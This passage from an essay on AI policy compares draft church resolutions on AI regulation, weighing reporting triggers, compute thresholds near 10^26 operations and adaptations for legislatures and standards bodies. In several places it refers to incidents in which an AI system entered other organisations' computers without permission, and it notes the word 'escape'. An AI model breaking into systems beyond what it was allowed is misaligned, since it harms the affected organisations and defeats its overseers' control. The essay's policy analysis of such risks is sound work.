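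The word "incident" would have had the opposite problem. Mills (2026) reported for the news site Axios in September that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents. "Serious harm that nobody intended" mostly avoids both problems, but it literally covers a driverless taxi knocking down a cyclist, so the Committee's first report might have been about a traffic accident. If such events kept happening, the Committee would have had to send the Council about six reports a year. Tying the reports to the January and July editions of the annex would have cut that to two.

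The same trigger doesn't cover the harm closest to a church's own work. In October 2024 a Florida mother sued Character.AI, whose chatbots play fictional characters, over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had been confiding in one of them. A disputed lawsuit isn't confirmation by a developer or a public authority, so the Committee would have had no duty to report and no deadline, though it would have had 60 days to respond to a break-in at a software company. A clause covering claims that a judge allows to go ahead would have applied in May 2025, but it is easy to think of for someone who already knows about the case.

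Confirming an incident also depends on a company looking for it. Anthropic's earliest incidents dated from April, and neither of the two organisations it had reached by July 30 had noticed anything. If OpenAI had kept quiet, Anthropic might not have begun its review, and no trigger based on disclosure would have fired.

### Frontier models under 10^26

The weaker text's request to Congress was out of date by December 4, 2026, less than two and a half years after the vote. That day, Kaplan disclosed that most of the year's Claude models fell below 10^26 operations.

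Until the 2027 Assembly, the church's lobbyists would also have been asking for a looser rule than Anthropic, one of the companies it would apply to. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish as saying that a 10^26 threshold on its own had left the Hugging Face break-in outside regulation. Since June 2026 Anthropic had been recommending 10^25, which McCandlish expected to cover more of the company's models.

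Updating the number might not be enough. On LessWrong, backslashN worried that if capable models need so little computing, governments can't police AI by monitoring large clusters of chips. McCandlish wanted regulators to look at what models can do and how fast AI is speeding up research, as well as the size of a single training run.

The stronger text contains no threshold, so nothing in it became false, but it gives a lobbyist much less to work with. A congressional aide who asked in 2024 what the church wanted would have heard only that companies should prevent serious harm. The weaker text contained a specific request, with a number that was still reasonable at the time. Under the stronger text, the Committee would have had to work out a request and get the Council to approve it, which might have taken until 2025.

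### A text whose author could not know

Both samples were written with hindsight in December 2026, so the comparison is unfair. The claim that chatbots cannot reason is in the weaker text because o1 was about to contradict it. The trigger on unintended harm avoids the word "escape" because Anthropic's account shows how that word could cause problems. A drafter in 2024 would have had no reason to prefer either wording.

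Curlin's proposal works as a check because its author had no such advantage. It did better than the weaker sample. It asks governments to restrict or ban faked images of people for purposes of sexual exploitation, which the Grok images of early 2026 made urgent. In the explanation, Curlin predicted that AI would "likely be radically different" by the 2027 convention, which proved correct, partly because the prediction was so general. The proposal's weak points are the phrase about products and the frequent use of "generative AI", which could lead to arguments over whether a request covers an agent that breaks into computers.

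An earlier Episcopal resolution, which The Episcopal Church reprinted with Curlin's, shows how quickly a text that names a technology can become outdated. In July 2022 the convention called for regulation of cryptocurrencies and non-fungible tokens (digital certificates of ownership) to reduce their effect on the environment. That September Ethereum, the network on which people traded most of those tokens, changed its method of checking transactions and cut its electricity use by more than 99%. After about two months, the request was largely obsolete for the tokens, though it still made sense for Bitcoin.

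The stronger sample therefore beats a careful text from 2024 by less than it beats the weaker sample, and some of that advantage comes from hindsight. A denomination could run a fairer test by having two people draft rival texts in 2027, leaving both with its archivist, and asking members in 2030 to judge them against events since then.

### Legislatures and standards bodies

Other institutions could use the same five layers but would need different wording. A legislature can fine people, so they need to know beforehand what the law forbids. A standards body needs requirements that two inspectors would judge the same way.

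| Layer | Church assembly | Legislature | Standards body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principles | Duties that members interpret in good faith | Aims that guide the courts, plus separate duties that state who must do what by when, and the penalty | Aims in the introduction, plus requirements with a pass-or-fail test |
| Dated facts | An annex that the committee reissues twice a year | Findings with no legal force; definitions stay in the law itself | Test methods and test data in a separate document with its own date |
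| Standing body | Interprets the text and adds duties | A regulator amends lists within stated limits, after public notice, for future conduct only | A technical committee clarifies requirements; members vote on changes |
| Expiry | Each annex ends after a year | Lists expire or come up for review; duties stay; existing contracts get a transition period | Test methods come up for review early; each certificate names the edition used |
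| Triggers | A report to the Council; doubt counts as yes | A published finding by the regulator, then a notice period; doubt favours the accused | A set rate of reported defects starts an early revision |

A legislature would have to substantially change the request that developers prevent serious harm before making it law. Nobody could fairly fine a company under the current wording, because "serious" and "prevent" are both open to argument. An enforceable duty might require developers to notify a regulator within 72 hours of learning that their AI system has entered another organisation's computers without permission. Anthropic identified its three incidents on a Friday and contacted the affected organisations the following Monday, so a company acting at that pace could narrowly meet the deadline. However, this duty covers only break-ins, and legislators would need another one for the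 next kind of harm.

Legislators who want a compute threshold could write a law that covers any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, plus any other model that the regulator designates after published tests. Developers would know before training whether a model would exceed the threshold. Designation would be less predictable, so the law should give them notice and a right to appeal.

A standards body would start from the next-day rule on pastoral care. It can't test whether a pastor is attentive, but it can require the software to deliver every request to a named person within an hour. An inspector could then send 200 sample requests at random times and fail the product if any went missing. If all 200 arrived, the inspector could be 95% confident that the product loses fewer than about 1.5% of requests, since

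1 − 0.05^(1/200) ≈ 0.015.

A body that wanted the limit at 0.1% would need about 3,000 sample requests. The church would still be responsible for making sure someone reads the messages after they arrive.
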